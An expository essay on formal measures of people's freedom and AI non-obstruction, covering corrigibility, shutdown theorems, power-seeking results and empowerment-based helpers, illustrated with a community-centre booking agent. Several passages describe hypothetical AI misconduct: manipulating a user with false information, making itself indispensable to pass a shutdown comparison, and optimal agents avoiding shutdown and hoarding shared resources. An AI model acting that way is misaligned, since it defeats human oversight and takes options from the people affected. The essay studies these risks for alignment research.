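If she is sure to want pancakes, an AI that picks pancakes is non-obstructive, and it gives her something she couldn't get alone. But if S contains all three goals, the AI obstructs at least one of them whatever it picks, because its choice doesn't depend on her goal and hers would. An AI that asked what she wanted and provided it would score 10 in every row. Letting people direct and correct an AI is therefore one way to satisfy the condition when nobody knows their goals in advance.

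### The plan a person would actually follow

Calculating V_P requires knowing what the human would do if P were her goal. Turner represents this with a function, pol, that takes a goal and returns her plan for it. If the goal is to paint the walls blue, pol returns her best plan for doing so. Because pol describes a real person with limited knowledge, that plan may not be the best one possible.

As a result, non-obstruction can detect some interference with how a person chooses. Suppose the booking agent cancels nothing but falsely tells Ana that the choir is full, and she believes it. All five activities are still available, so her option set hasn't changed. But if she turns out to be a singer, she will now go swimming, and the value she attains falls from 10 to 6. Turner gives the example of someone who asks an AI for help buying shoes and ends up with blue ones whatever she wanted at the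 start. The AI is probably manipulating her, and it obstructs most of the preferences she might have had.

Nobody can compute pol for a real person across a wide range of goals. Turner accepts this, but says it doesn't matter for his purpose of analysing what people want from an AI. It matters more when the condition is used as a test, because an assessor who overestimates how well people plan will miss real losses. Suppose the agent moves the choir to another hall and announces the move only in the council's minutes. Ana doesn't read the minutes, so an assessor who assumes she does will underestimate her loss.

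### Ana's three plans

If Ana always takes the best activity she can reach, V_P is the best-option value of her set under preference P. Non-obstruction then has the same form as Foster's effective freedom, because both require that she lose nothing under any preference on the list. Plan 1 is therefore non-obstructive, and plans 2 and 3 are obstructive.

The condition compares each plan only with the AI being off, and a plan either passes or fails, so the condition can't show which of the two is worse. A plan that cancelled all five activities would fail just as plan 2 does, although effective freedom would rank it lower.

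The list of goals matters as much as it did for effective freedom. If Ana might also want to learn Italian, plan 1 fails too, and the agent can't book a room under any of the three plans. The agent could pass only by making up for the loss, for example by arranging an Italian conversation group that she would value at least as much as the course.

Turner's game has only one human, who also decides whether to switch the AI on. In the booking case that person is the client, and all three plans serve the client equally well. Non-obstruction protects Ana only if someone also checks what she can attain.

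### Obedience and vigilance

Carey and Everitt prove a theorem connecting non-obstruction to shutdown. In their model, an AI acts, a human decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI decides whether to comply. The AI is *obedient* if it is certain to shut down when asked. The human is *vigilant* if, given what she knows, she asks for shutdown whenever she could expect to be better off with the AI shut down. The theorem covers changes in the human's values, and the resulting changes in her behaviour, that don't make her less vigilant. An AI is non-obstructive under all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures that she is vigilant.

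The example of a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks illustrates why doing what someone wants isn't enough. The chatbot still stops when it should, because it has worked out whether she really wants to continue. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, her expected utility would be −1 with this chatbot and 0 if it shut down.

The theorem leaves a loophole, because an AI can pass the comparison with shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose residents could attain a utility of 10 before a booking agent arrived. The agent replaces the centre's old booking system, and residents can then attain 6 while it is running and 0 if someone shuts it down. The agent passes because 6 is more than 0, though it would fail Turner's comparison with never being switched on, because 6 is less than 10. Carey and Everitt close the loophole by also requiring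 *caution*, which means that shutting the AI down must not leave the human below a neutral level of utility.

Their guarantee also depends on the human being able to request a shutdown. Ana has no way to do that.

### Choosing the goals and the baseline

The list has to exclude some goals, because every AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, and any irreversible act makes some goal unachievable. Turner excludes goals he considers silly, and thinks that having AI systems obstruct plainly immoral goals, such as torture, would reduce misuse. Somebody then has to decide which goals are silly or immoral. This is easy in Ana's case, but it would be harder if a resident's goal were to keep a rival group out of the building.

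"AI off" can also be a misleading baseline. Suppose that with this booking agent off, the client would use a rival that cancels both swimming and choir. Ana would then have only the language courses, worth 10 to her as a language learner, 3 as a swimmer and 2 as a singer. Plans 2 and 3 are at least as good as this baseline under every preference, so both now pass. At the extreme, an AI that destroys the world counts as non-obstructive if another AI would have destroyed it anyway. Turner agrees that this is a silly baseline. One could instead compare the plans with a world in which nobody uses such an agent, but that world becomes hard to describe once these agents are common.

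An AI can also pass and still be useless. One that hid, replaced the electricity it had used and later destroyed itself would obstruct almost nothing. Non-obstruction is only a minimum standard, so a designer would have to combine it with a task. For example, the booking agent could choose, from the plans that pass, the one that gets its client the best room.

### When "no loss" is too strict

A more serious objection is that non-obstruction rules out some changes most people would welcome. An AI that lowers attainable utility by 1 for a single goal and raises it by 10 for all the others fails the test, while an AI that raises it by 1 for a single goal and leaves the rest unchanged passes.

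Strict non-obstruction could stop an AI from giving useful advice. Suppose someone doesn't yet know whether she wants P or Q, and her current plan works perfectly for Q but only 40% as well as possible for P. An AI knows of a plan that works 99% as well for Q and far better for P. If telling her about it would lead her to adopt it, her attainable utility for Q would fall slightly, so a strictly non-obstructive AI couldn't tell her.

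The condition could also lock in a mistake. Suppose that without the AI, people would rush to remake the world for some narrow goal, such as a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles, and later regret it. They would largely achieve that goal, and the AI must not leave them achieving less of it. If they might stop to reconsider, and would then achieve less of it, the AI may have to prevent them from stopping.

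Turner agreed that this is a problem and suggested allowing a small margin, such as requiring that people can attain at least 98% of what they could attain without the AI. The person choosing between P and Q could then get her advice. Even thousands of years of reflection might reduce what people could eventually attain by less than 2%. But small losses can add up when there are many agents. If we compare each agent with the situation the previous one left, 35 successive losses of 2% would leave a person with less than half of what she started with.

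Turner replies more broadly that non-obstruction helps explain why people want corrigible AI, and is not a proposed rule for choosing an AI's actions. He compares it to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but don't explain how to get to the Moon. This answers the objection that an AI trained on the condition would behave badly. It doesn't show that "no loss under any goal" captures everything people want from being able to correct an AI, since they may also want the AI to help them notice their mistakes.

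### Power as an average

Averaging over goals allows a large gain to outweigh a small loss. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V_R(s) − R(s)],

where V_R(s) is attainable utility for R from state s, and γ is the discount factor. They subtract R(s), the reward for the current state, because nobody can control where they start. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Apart from these adjustments, the formula is Arrow's expected best-option value, with reward functions in place of preferences.

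Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. As with AUP's random goals, power ranks simple choices like these in the same order as counting the states the agent can choose.

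The paper applies the formula to an AI agent, but we can also calculate it for a person. An AI satisfies non-obstruction exactly when it doesn't lower the person's average attainable utility, whatever probabilities the goals have. Effective freedom is related to Arrow's average in the same way. With particular probabilities, the average can also rank plans 2 and 3, which non-obstruction can't do.

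The standard formula can give odd results because it assumes perfect planning. It would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery just because some plan has you buying the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore give a second version that uses the best plan the agent knows. In their example, an agent could end up in any of five states, but two of them are almost impossible to find by chance. With random rewards as before, its power is 0.5 if it acts at random, 0.75 if it knows how to reach the three easy states, and about 0.83 if it can reach all five. Under this version, sending Ana a clear timetable could increase her power without adding an activity.

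### Why agents tend to keep options open

The paper's main results concern what an agent would do if it planned perfectly. For example, an agent might face a left door that leads to one room and a right door that leads to two. It can't come back once it has gone through a door, and it can stay in any room it reaches. If one room has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the reward can be placed in three ways. Going left is best for one of them and going right is best for the other two.

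Turner and colleagues generalise this. Suppose the possible futures after one action include a copy of those after another, with different states in the same arrangement. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states in question only by taking one of these two actions now. Then keeping options open tends to be optimal, in the sense that for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards across states make the first action optimal as make the second optimal.

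An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time need only compare the states or cycles in which it could end up. Shutdown is often a single state that the agent can never leave, so if the agent could instead settle in several other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, a fully observable environment, and an optimal agent. Even then, the action that gives the agent more power isn't always optimal. In one counterexample, an action with a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, while an action with a power of 2/3 is optimal for the rest. The first action gives access to more end states, but takes a longer route to the ones that the second reaches directly.

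### When the options are shared

These theorems are about the agent's own options, but they bear on other people's when both depend on the same limited resources. Suppose a community centre has four open evening slots, and anyone can reserve them and cancel without penalty. The booking agent's client will want one but hasn't decided which. If each slot's value to the client is a random number between 0 and 1, the best slot the agent holds is worth 0.5 on average if it holds one and 0.8 if it holds all four. An agent that considers only its client will therefore hold all four until she decides, which leaves no evening for neighbours who want to start a chess club.

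Turner and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that agents that care enough about the long run will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others. In his thesis, Turner argues that an AI with wrongly specified goals will compete with people for resources, because "there are only so many resources to go around".

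The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems support such fears. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he objects to counting every rearrangement of rewards equally, since designers don't choose rewards at random. A person could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Under most rearrangements of the moral values of these acts, helping would not be the best option, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

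Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would see that Dreamland is much like being shut down, then counting states is a poor way to predict what they will do. Otherwise, designers could make them harmless by offering them Dreamland.

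He adds that an agent can keep its options open without taking everything, and cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Simple rules can also limit hoarding. If the centre charged the equivalent of 0.1 units of value for each reservation, the agent would do best to hold two slots, because a third would add only about 0.08.

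Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. If the booking agent's reward depended only on the client's satisfaction, it would hold all four slots when reservations are free. If its designers had also made it value the chess club's evening, it might release three of them.

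## Several people at once: whose losses count, and how much

The booking agent left the chess club without an evening by holding all four evening slots, even though it cancelled nothing. This can happen whenever people draw on a limited supply, because one person's option set then depends on what the others do. Suppose the choir has one place left, which either Ana or a neighbour can take, but not both. If we include the choir in both option sets, we count two places when there is only one, and if we leave it out of both, we count none.

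### Dividing a limited supply

Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (1996), in *Individual Freedom of Choice in a Social Setting*, limit how many people can have an option in their sets at the same time. With one choir place the limit is one, so the place is either in Ana's set or in her neighbour's. Under the weighted counting that follows from their theorem, the total is the same whichever of them has it.

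The philosopher Hillel Steiner, whose index of freedom came up earlier, goes further and claims that liberty is only ever redistributed, never created or destroyed. On his view, being free to do something means controlling the physical things and places it requires, so when one person loses control of them, somebody else gains it. If the booking agent cancels choir, the singers' freedom to use the room becomes the client's. If Steiner is right, an AI agent could move liberty from one person to another but could never reduce the total.

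Ian Carter rejects this claim in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He holds that a person's freedom depends on which combinations of actions other people would let her carry out. Total freedom can therefore rise or fall, depending on how people are disposed to behave as well as on who controls what. Two groups that share a hall on different evenings can both meet, but if each tries to lock the other out, there may be weeks when neither meets.

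### What other people might do

In *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, Bervoets (2006) models a case in which both people can try for the last place. He compares *game forms*, which list what each person can do and the outcome of every combination of their actions, but not what anybody wants. He ranks them by one person's preferences alone, because people rarely know exactly what all their neighbours want.

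Suppose Ana is a singer who values choir at 10, swimming at 6 and any language course at 2. Everyone signs up at the same moment, and only the choir is short of places. If Ana and the neighbour both try for the choir place, he gets it and she ends up with nothing, worth 0. Bervoets's *Max* ranking uses the best outcome that could occur, which is 10. His *MaxMin* ranking uses the best outcome she can guarantee whatever the others do, which is 6, from swimming. If the booking agent cancels swimming, Max stays at 10 but MaxMin falls to 2.

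Bervoets derives each ranking from four axioms. Two are common to both. When everyone has only one possible action, game forms rank as Ana ranks their outcomes. And giving Ana an extra action changes nothing if she would be strictly less free with that action alone. The other axioms concern what happens when somebody else gains an action:

- **For Max**, it never makes Ana less free. It also can't make her freer if she would be less free were it his only action.
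- **For MaxMin**, it never makes Ana freer. It also can't make her less free if she would be freer were it his only action.

Each view fits some cases. A man who walks in a forest every weekend may stop going once his neighbours gain the right to hunt there, even though nobody has forbidden it. But when a country lets its doctors practise modern medicine as well as traditional medicine, patients benefit from an option that only the doctors received. Bervoets concedes that both rankings are crude, since each looks at a single outcome and treats other people's freedom as always good or always bad for Ana. He finds MaxMin easier to defend.

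Bervoets's later paper, *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (2009), leaves preferences out altogether and counts how many different outcomes could follow from each of a person's actions. One of his two rankings uses the person's most predictable action, and fewer possible outcomes are better. If we describe outcomes only by where Ana ends up, trying for the choir could lead to two outcomes and going swimming to one. Cancelling swimming wouldn't change her score, because signing up for Spanish is just as predictable.

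### What other people are likely to do

MaxMin protects Ana against a neighbour who may have no interest in singing. *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom* (Sher, 2015) uses people's actual behaviour instead. A person's *effective menu* contains everything she can bring about by changing her own action while others behave as they do. Since she can't be sure what they will do, each option in it is a lottery. If there is a 30% chance that the neighbour tries for the choir place, trying for it is worth 7 to Ana, so losing swimming doesn't lower the value of her menu. If the chance is 50%, trying for it is worth only 5, and losing swimming lowers the value of her menu from 6 to 5. A booking agent could therefore lower the value of Ana's effective menu by advertising the last choir place widely.

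Sher's example is a bicycle that several people share. The chance that somebody else wants it when you do is 1/6. But people who think they may want it soon keep it in their rooms, so it is missing 1/3 of the time. Everyone has the same right to the bicycle as before, yet your chance of finding it has fallen from 5/6 to 2/3. Those who keep it in their rooms gain some certainty, but nothing guarantees that they gain as much as the others lose, which supports Carter against Steiner.

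Sher gives each effective menu two values. Its instrumental value is Arrow's measure, the expected value of the best lottery for someone who doesn't yet know her preferences. Its intrinsic value extends Nehring and Puppe's attribute weights to lotteries, so it gives credit for access to options that she would never take. He then proves that an overall evaluation of a social arrangement must rank arrangements by

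the sum of wᵢ × person i's instrumental value − κ × the sum of w′ᵢ × person i's lost intrinsic freedom.

A person's lost intrinsic freedom is how far their menu falls short of complete control over the outcome, which not everyone can have. The weights w and w′ are positive, and κ sets how much intrinsic freedom counts relative to welfare. The proof assumes that the evaluation rises with each person's instrumental and intrinsic values and depends on nothing else, and that a lottery between two arrangements is worth the probability-weighted average of their values.

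The subtraction limits what people can gain by controlling others. In one of Sher's examples, two people each have a shirt, and somebody must decide who chooses each shirt's colour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a busybody would gain 3 by choosing his neighbour's shirt instead of his own, and that she would lose 0.5 by having to choose his. A plain sum of utilities favours the swap by 2.5. If losing control of one's own shirt is also an intrinsic loss of 1.5, the two people together lose another 3, which outweighs the 2.5, so each should choose their own. The shirts stand for the things people think a person should decide for herself, such as where she goes and what she says.

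Sher points out that the assumption about lotteries may conflict with fairness. If giving all the control to one person is as good as giving it to another, the assumption implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than just picking one, though many people would prefer the coin. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Where people can't agree on them, Sher suggests ranking one arrangement above another only when every set of weights in a range ranks them that way.

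### Rewarding an agent for other people's prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues put weights of this kind into an AI agent's reward. They assume that the agent finishes its task first and that other agents, human or artificial, then act in the world as it left it. The agent has a list of *value functions*, each with a probability. Each function gives the return somebody can expect from any state. The functions may belong to different people or be several guesses about one person. They describe what others can achieve with their own abilities and habits, unlike the attainable utilities in AUP.

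At each step, the agent receives α₁ × its task reward. When it finishes in state s′, it also receives γ × α₂ × F(s′), where γ is the discount factor and F measures how others will fare. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ set the weight on the agent's own reward and on how others fare, and the agent ignores either one if its coefficient is 0.

| Rule | What F measures |
|---|---|
| Expected return | the average of V(s′) over the value functions V, weighted by probability |
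| Worst case | the lowest V(s′) of any value function that might be correct |
| Losses only | the same average as for expected return, but with any V(s′) above its value in the starting state cut down to that value |

Another version gives each person i her own coefficient αᵢ. The agent can then add up everyone's weighted expected returns, or use a worst-off rule, under which it receives only the lowest one. The worst-off rule differs from the worst case. For Ana under plan 3, the worst case uses her lowest possible value, 6, while the worst-off rule uses her average, about 8.67, and then compares her with Ben.

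The coefficients can backfire under the worst-off rule, because the agent multiplies each person's expected return by their coefficient before it looks for the lowest figure. Suppose Ana's expected return is 8 and Ben's is 3. If both coefficients are 1, the agent attends to Ben. If a designer tries to favour Ben by raising his coefficient to 4, his figure becomes 12 and the agent attends to Ana instead. When returns are negative, as they are in the paper's experiments, raising a person's coefficient lowers their figure, so the agent is more likely to attend to them.

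### One key in Craft-World

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tried this in Craft-World, a small grid modelled on the game Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box, which takes wood, a hammer and a key to the factory. There is only one key, and each agent loses 1 unit of reward per step.

In the first experiment, the agents took turns and the first one followed the expected-return rule. With α₂ at 0, it left with the key, so the second couldn't make a box. With a small positive α₂, it put the key back on its way out. As α₂ rose further, it also carried spare materials to the factory for the second agent, although leaving extra wood reduced its own reward by 12, and left the key near the entrance. The total reward was highest at an intermediate value of α₂. Above that, the first agent did work that the second could have done for the same or a smaller loss of reward.

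In another experiment, both agents acted at the same time, and the considerate agent received a share α₂ of the other agent's reward at every step. The other agent followed a fixed routine.

| α₂ | What the considerate agent does | Its reward | The other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below about 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| about 0.011 to 1 | makes its box, then returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
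| above 1 | lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The rewards determine where the behaviour changes. Returning the key reduces the considerate agent's reward by 1 and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Letting the other go first reduces the considerate agent's reward by 8 and spares the other a loss of 8, so it is worthwhile only if α₂ exceeds 1. A tiny amount of concern was enough to prevent most of the harm here because the harm was so much larger than the reward given up to avoid it. The booking agent's case is harder, since it can't get a room without cancelling something.

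The researchers compared the three rules for F on a different grid, where agents entering from different places want to play with a doll and the first to play decides where to leave it. Under the expected-return rule, the first agent left the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case rule, it chose the spot that minimised the distance for whoever was farthest away. Under the losses-only rule, it left the doll where it had found it, because any move would have made one of the agents worse off.

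### When one person's gain hides another's loss

The doll also illustrates a weakness of the expected-return rule, which lets the majority's gain offset one agent's loss. Suppose Ben values swimming at 8 and choir at 3. Before any booking, Ana's best option is worth 10 and Ben's 8, for a total of 18. The agent carries out plan 2, which cancels swimming, and also starts a class that only Ana can attend and that she would value at 15 whatever her preference. Ana's best option is now worth 15 and Ben's 3, so the total is still 18. With equal coefficients, the agent has no reason to avoid Ben's loss.

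The losses-only rule treats Ana's 15 as 10, so the total falls to 13 and Ben's loss counts in full. But Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that even under this rule an agent might do harm and then just enough good to balance it. This can happen whenever the harm and the good affect the same value function. Their model allows one function to stand for a whole group, and if one function covers the entire neighbourhood, Ana's gain offsets Ben's loss again. If Ben has his own function, the agent can offset his loss only with something Ben values.

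Individual coefficients can also shift a burden from one person to another. In another example from the paper, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden. Its owner loses 20 each time someone walks through it. An agent that gives her no weight takes the short path. It walks round the garden if her coefficient is 1. If her coefficient is 10, each trespass counts as a loss of 200, so the agent builds a fence despite a penalty of 50. The fence forces the third agent to take the longer way as well.

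The researchers list other limitations. An agent that expects to lose reward for its effects on others may avoid finishing at all, though they prove that it will finish if, among other conditions, every step gives it a negative reward and future rewards aren't discounted. They don't explain how an agent could obtain realistic value functions. It may also be hard to find coefficients that correct for differences in the scale of people's utilities.

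Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues returned to these rules in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), as a way of respecting people whose values differ. They describe a robot chef in a student kitchen, which should leave some milk for others and keep allergens out of their food. They suggest a *generalised Gini* rule, which gives more weight to people with lower expected returns, and voting as a way to combine values within a group.

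They also describe a reward based on what others can still do. The agent has a list of tasks that people may want to start after it finishes, with a probability for each, and its reward rises with the chance that the chosen task is still possible. If all the tasks are equally likely, the reward is proportional to the number that people can still start, which is the counting rule applied to other people's options.

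### Ana and Ben

Each plan removes two options in total, but plan 1 takes both from Ana, while plans 2 and 3 take one from each person.

| | No booking | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options left to Ana and Ben | 5 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Sum | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Options of whoever has fewest | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum, with double weight for whoever has fewest | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
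| Does everyone keep at least two? | yes | yes | no | no |

The sum is the same for every plan, although only plans 2 and 3 leave Ben with no choice to make. The sum also depends on how many people are in each position. If 20 residents have Ana's options and one has Ben's, plan 1 removes 40 options and each of the other plans removes 21. An agent that minimised the sum would then take away one of Ben's two activities so that the other residents could keep more languages.

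The worst-off rule favours plan 1 however many residents are in Ana's position. But it ignores losses to anyone who isn't worst off, so the agent could cut Ana's activities from five to two without changing the lowest figure, even if it didn't need the extra room. Giving more weight to people with few options, as the Gini rule does and as a later measure of human power does with an inequality-averse formula, avoids both extremes, but someone has to choose how much extra weight to give. With 20 residents like Ana, plan 1 comes out ahead only if Ben's loss of an option counts more than 20 times as much as the same loss to one of them.

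Aiming for equality itself can favor a plan that takes options from one person and gives none to the other. The economist Laurence Kranich used four axioms to derive a measure of inequality between two people's option sets. The measure is the difference in their number of options. For Ana and Ben, this difference is three with no booking and under plans 2 and 3, but one under plan 1. By this measure, plan 1 is better than no booking, although Ana loses two activities and Ben gains none.

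A *guaranteed minimum* protects people without requiring equality. London and Heidari's first condition has this form. If everyone must keep at least two activities, only plan 1 passes. If the minimum is one, all three plans pass, and if it is three, they all fail, because Ben had only two before the agent acted. A designer who set the minimum at three would need a further rule that the agent mustn't take options from anyone already below it. Plan 1 would then pass, since it leaves Ana with three and Ben with his original two.

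All these figures rest on the assumption that Ben is worse off with fewer options, which may be wrong. If he only wants to swim, plan 3 doesn't harm him, but plan 2 takes away the one activity he cares about. Best-option value avoids this mistake. With Ana's original three preferences, plan 1 reduces the value of neither her best option nor Ben's, so it is acceptable under a sum, a worst-off rule or a minimum.

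The rules for combining people's losses matter more when every plan hurts someone. If Ana might also want to learn Italian, and all four preferences are equally likely, plans 1 and 3 are equally bad for her on Arrow's measure. Ben loses nothing under plan 1, but he loses something under plan 3 if he prefers choir to swimming. An agent that left Ben out of its list of value functions would treat the two plans as equally good.

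## Agents rewarded for widening someone else's choice

A booking agent is unlikely to have realistic value functions for Ana and Ben, or a complete list of the preferences they might turn out to have. Some researchers avoid needing either by rewarding an agent for how much choice another person has, regardless of how she wants to use it. Such an agent gains by adding options as well as by preserving existing ones.

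### Influence measured in bits

The usual measure is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much someone's actions can influence the states that follow. The definition uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) × log₂ p(s), over all possible states s.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The *mutual information* between a person's actions A and the later state S is the amount by which knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about the state:

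I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) defines empowerment as the maximum mutual information between T actions and the state T steps later, taken over all ways of choosing those actions.

If Ana ticks one of five activities on a form and always gets the one she ticked, her empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the centre instead ignores the forms and draws lots, Ana could still end up in any of the five activities, but her tick doesn't affect which one, so her empowerment is 0.

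If nothing depends on chance, H(S | A) is 0 and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states a person can reach. Empowerment then ranks situations in the same order as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule would if it counted future states as options. Plan 1 leaves Ana 1.58 bits, and plans 2 and 3 leave her 2 bits each, so plan 1 comes last.

### Clearing a path without knowing the goal

Du and colleagues used empowerment to train helpers. Their method, assistance via empowerment, gives the helper

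reward = general reward + c × the human's empowerment,

where the general reward covers matters such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment. In their illustration, a robot controls four doors. Opening all four would give a person no more empowerment than opening two, because one of the others is too small for her and the remaining one leads somewhere she can already go.

The obvious alternative to widening a person's choices is to work out what she wants and help her get it. Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated human and only the helper can move the blocks. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the human reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

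| Helper | Human trapped in a corner | Human trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises the human's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

A helper that infers the human's goal is faster when it has a short and correct list of possible goals. When it guesses wrong, it may put a block on the square the human wants. The human then waits beside the block, which gives the helper no further evidence, so the two stay stuck. An empowerment-maximising helper would move the block, but it takes longer because it also opens routes the human doesn't need.

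Computing empowerment was too slow for a test with real people, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute, the variance of the final positions in ten random simulations. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which a player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could change their commands but didn't know where the site was. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot rewarded for this variance in training, and 17% of the time with one trained without that reward. They also reported more control over the lander with the first copilot, 4.7 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

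The weight on empowerment, c, had to be small. When c was large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept the craft stable but stopped it from landing.

### Three measures of another agent's choice

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper to give another agent, the *leader*, more choice without knowing the leader's goal. They proposed three measures of choice. Let p(s′) be the probability that the leader is in state s′ after n steps, and π(a) the probability that it takes action a next.

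- **Discrete choice** is the number of states s′ for which p(s′) > 0.
- **Entropic choice** is −Σ p(s′) × log p(s′), the entropy of the leader's future state.
- **Immediate choice** is −Σ π(a) × log π(a), the entropy of the leader's next action.

Discrete choice applies the counting rule to future states, without a logarithm, so it has the same weaknesses. Entropic choice gives less weight to states the leader seldom visits. Immediate choice requires only a prediction of the leader's next move, not a simulation of the future. If each action leads to a different state and outcomes don't depend on chance, immediate choice equals entropic choice one step ahead.

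*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out that these measures are easier to compute than empowerment because counting the leader's choices requires information only about its states, not its actions. Because the measures ignore actions, they can count outcomes that a person has no control over. If the centre allocates activities by lot, Ana's discrete choice is 5 and her entropic choice is 2.32 bits, although she controls nothing.

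### Doors, corridors and games of tag

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested their helpers in small grids. In one, the leader's goal was behind a closed door that only the helper could open. In another, the goal was in a dead end, so the helper had to stay out of the leader's way. Helpers could learn both behaviors without being rewarded for the leader's success. The leader also tended to get more reward in situations where it had more choice.

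A short-sighted helper, however, sometimes blocked the corridor to the leader's goal, because the leader would have had little choice inside it. An agent that can move in four directions or stand still can reach 25 squares within three steps on an open floor, but only four from the closed end of a corridor one square wide. The difference shrinks over a longer period, since the leader can walk back out, but the measure still doesn't take into account that the leader wants to be at the end of the corridor.

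The hovering copilot made a similar mistake, and a booking agent could make it with Ana. If choir members must commit for a whole term, joining reduces the number of things she can do next Tuesday. An agent rewarded for that number would get more reward by not submitting her registration form.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also used two larger games. In one, agents forage for food, and in the other, a game of tag, the helper can protect the leader from pursuers. They compared their helpers with supervised ones, which they trained explicitly to cooperate with the leader. The helpers that maximised choice performed about as well as the supervised ones, and sometimes better.

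The result is impressive for a helper that doesn't know what the leader wants, but these games suit the method. In tag, a player with plenty of room to move is hard to catch, so having many options is nearly the same as succeeding. Ana's activities, by contrast, differ mostly in how much she wants them, and none of the three measures uses that information directly.

### How entropy can reward a loss

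Entropic and immediate choice do use it indirectly, through what the person is likely to do, and this can make matters worse. Suppose Ana picks choir with probability 0.6 and each of the other four activities with probability 0.1. The entropy of her choice is

−0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.44 + 1.33 = 1.77 bits.

Now the agent cancels choir, and Ana spreads her choice evenly over the other four. The entropy rises to log₂ 4, or 2 bits. An agent that maximised entropy would gain 0.23 bits by removing the activity she was most likely to choose.

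The incentive grows as Ana's preference gets stronger. The table keeps the assumption that she is equally likely to choose any of the other activities, before and after the cancellation.

| Probability that Ana picks choir | Entropy with all five activities | Entropy without choir |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.32 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.5 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.6 | 1.77 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.67 bits | 2 bits |

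Cancelling choir raises the entropy of her choice whenever she is more likely than not to choose it. If she were certain to choose choir, the entropy would be 0 whatever else was on the programme, the same as if she had no choice.

The result depends on what she does afterwards. If she went swimming whenever she would otherwise have sung, swimming would have a probability of 0.7 and each language 0.1, and the entropy would fall to 1.36 bits. An agent would need to predict her second choice to know whether the entropy would rise or fall.

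Discrete choice avoids the error, since it falls from 5 to 4. Empowerment in its original form also avoids it, falling from 2.32 bits to 2. This form considers every way Ana could choose instead of the way she does choose. But many recent papers use *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour and is unrelated to Foster's effective freedom. When nothing depends on chance, effective empowerment equals the entropy of Ana's outcome, so here it would also rise from 1.77 bits to 2. Heitzig and Potham have proposed an alternative to empowerment that starts from the goals a person can achieve.

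### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then spend time fixing a part based on a wrong assumption. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write only the code the programmer would predictably have written, and to stop where she has a real decision to make.

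A language model estimates how likely each stretch of existing code was, given the code before it. The assistant then learns to produce the longest stretch for which

−log₂ (estimated probability of the whole stretch) < η.

With η at 0.32, the probability must be above about 80%. If the next three pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6, the first two have a combined probability of 0.90 and all three have 0.54, so the assistant should stop after two.

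The training data came from 4,138 programming questions, each with an attempted solution by another language model. Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on 554 problems with a language model playing the programmer. Training with Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on the same data in a standard way.

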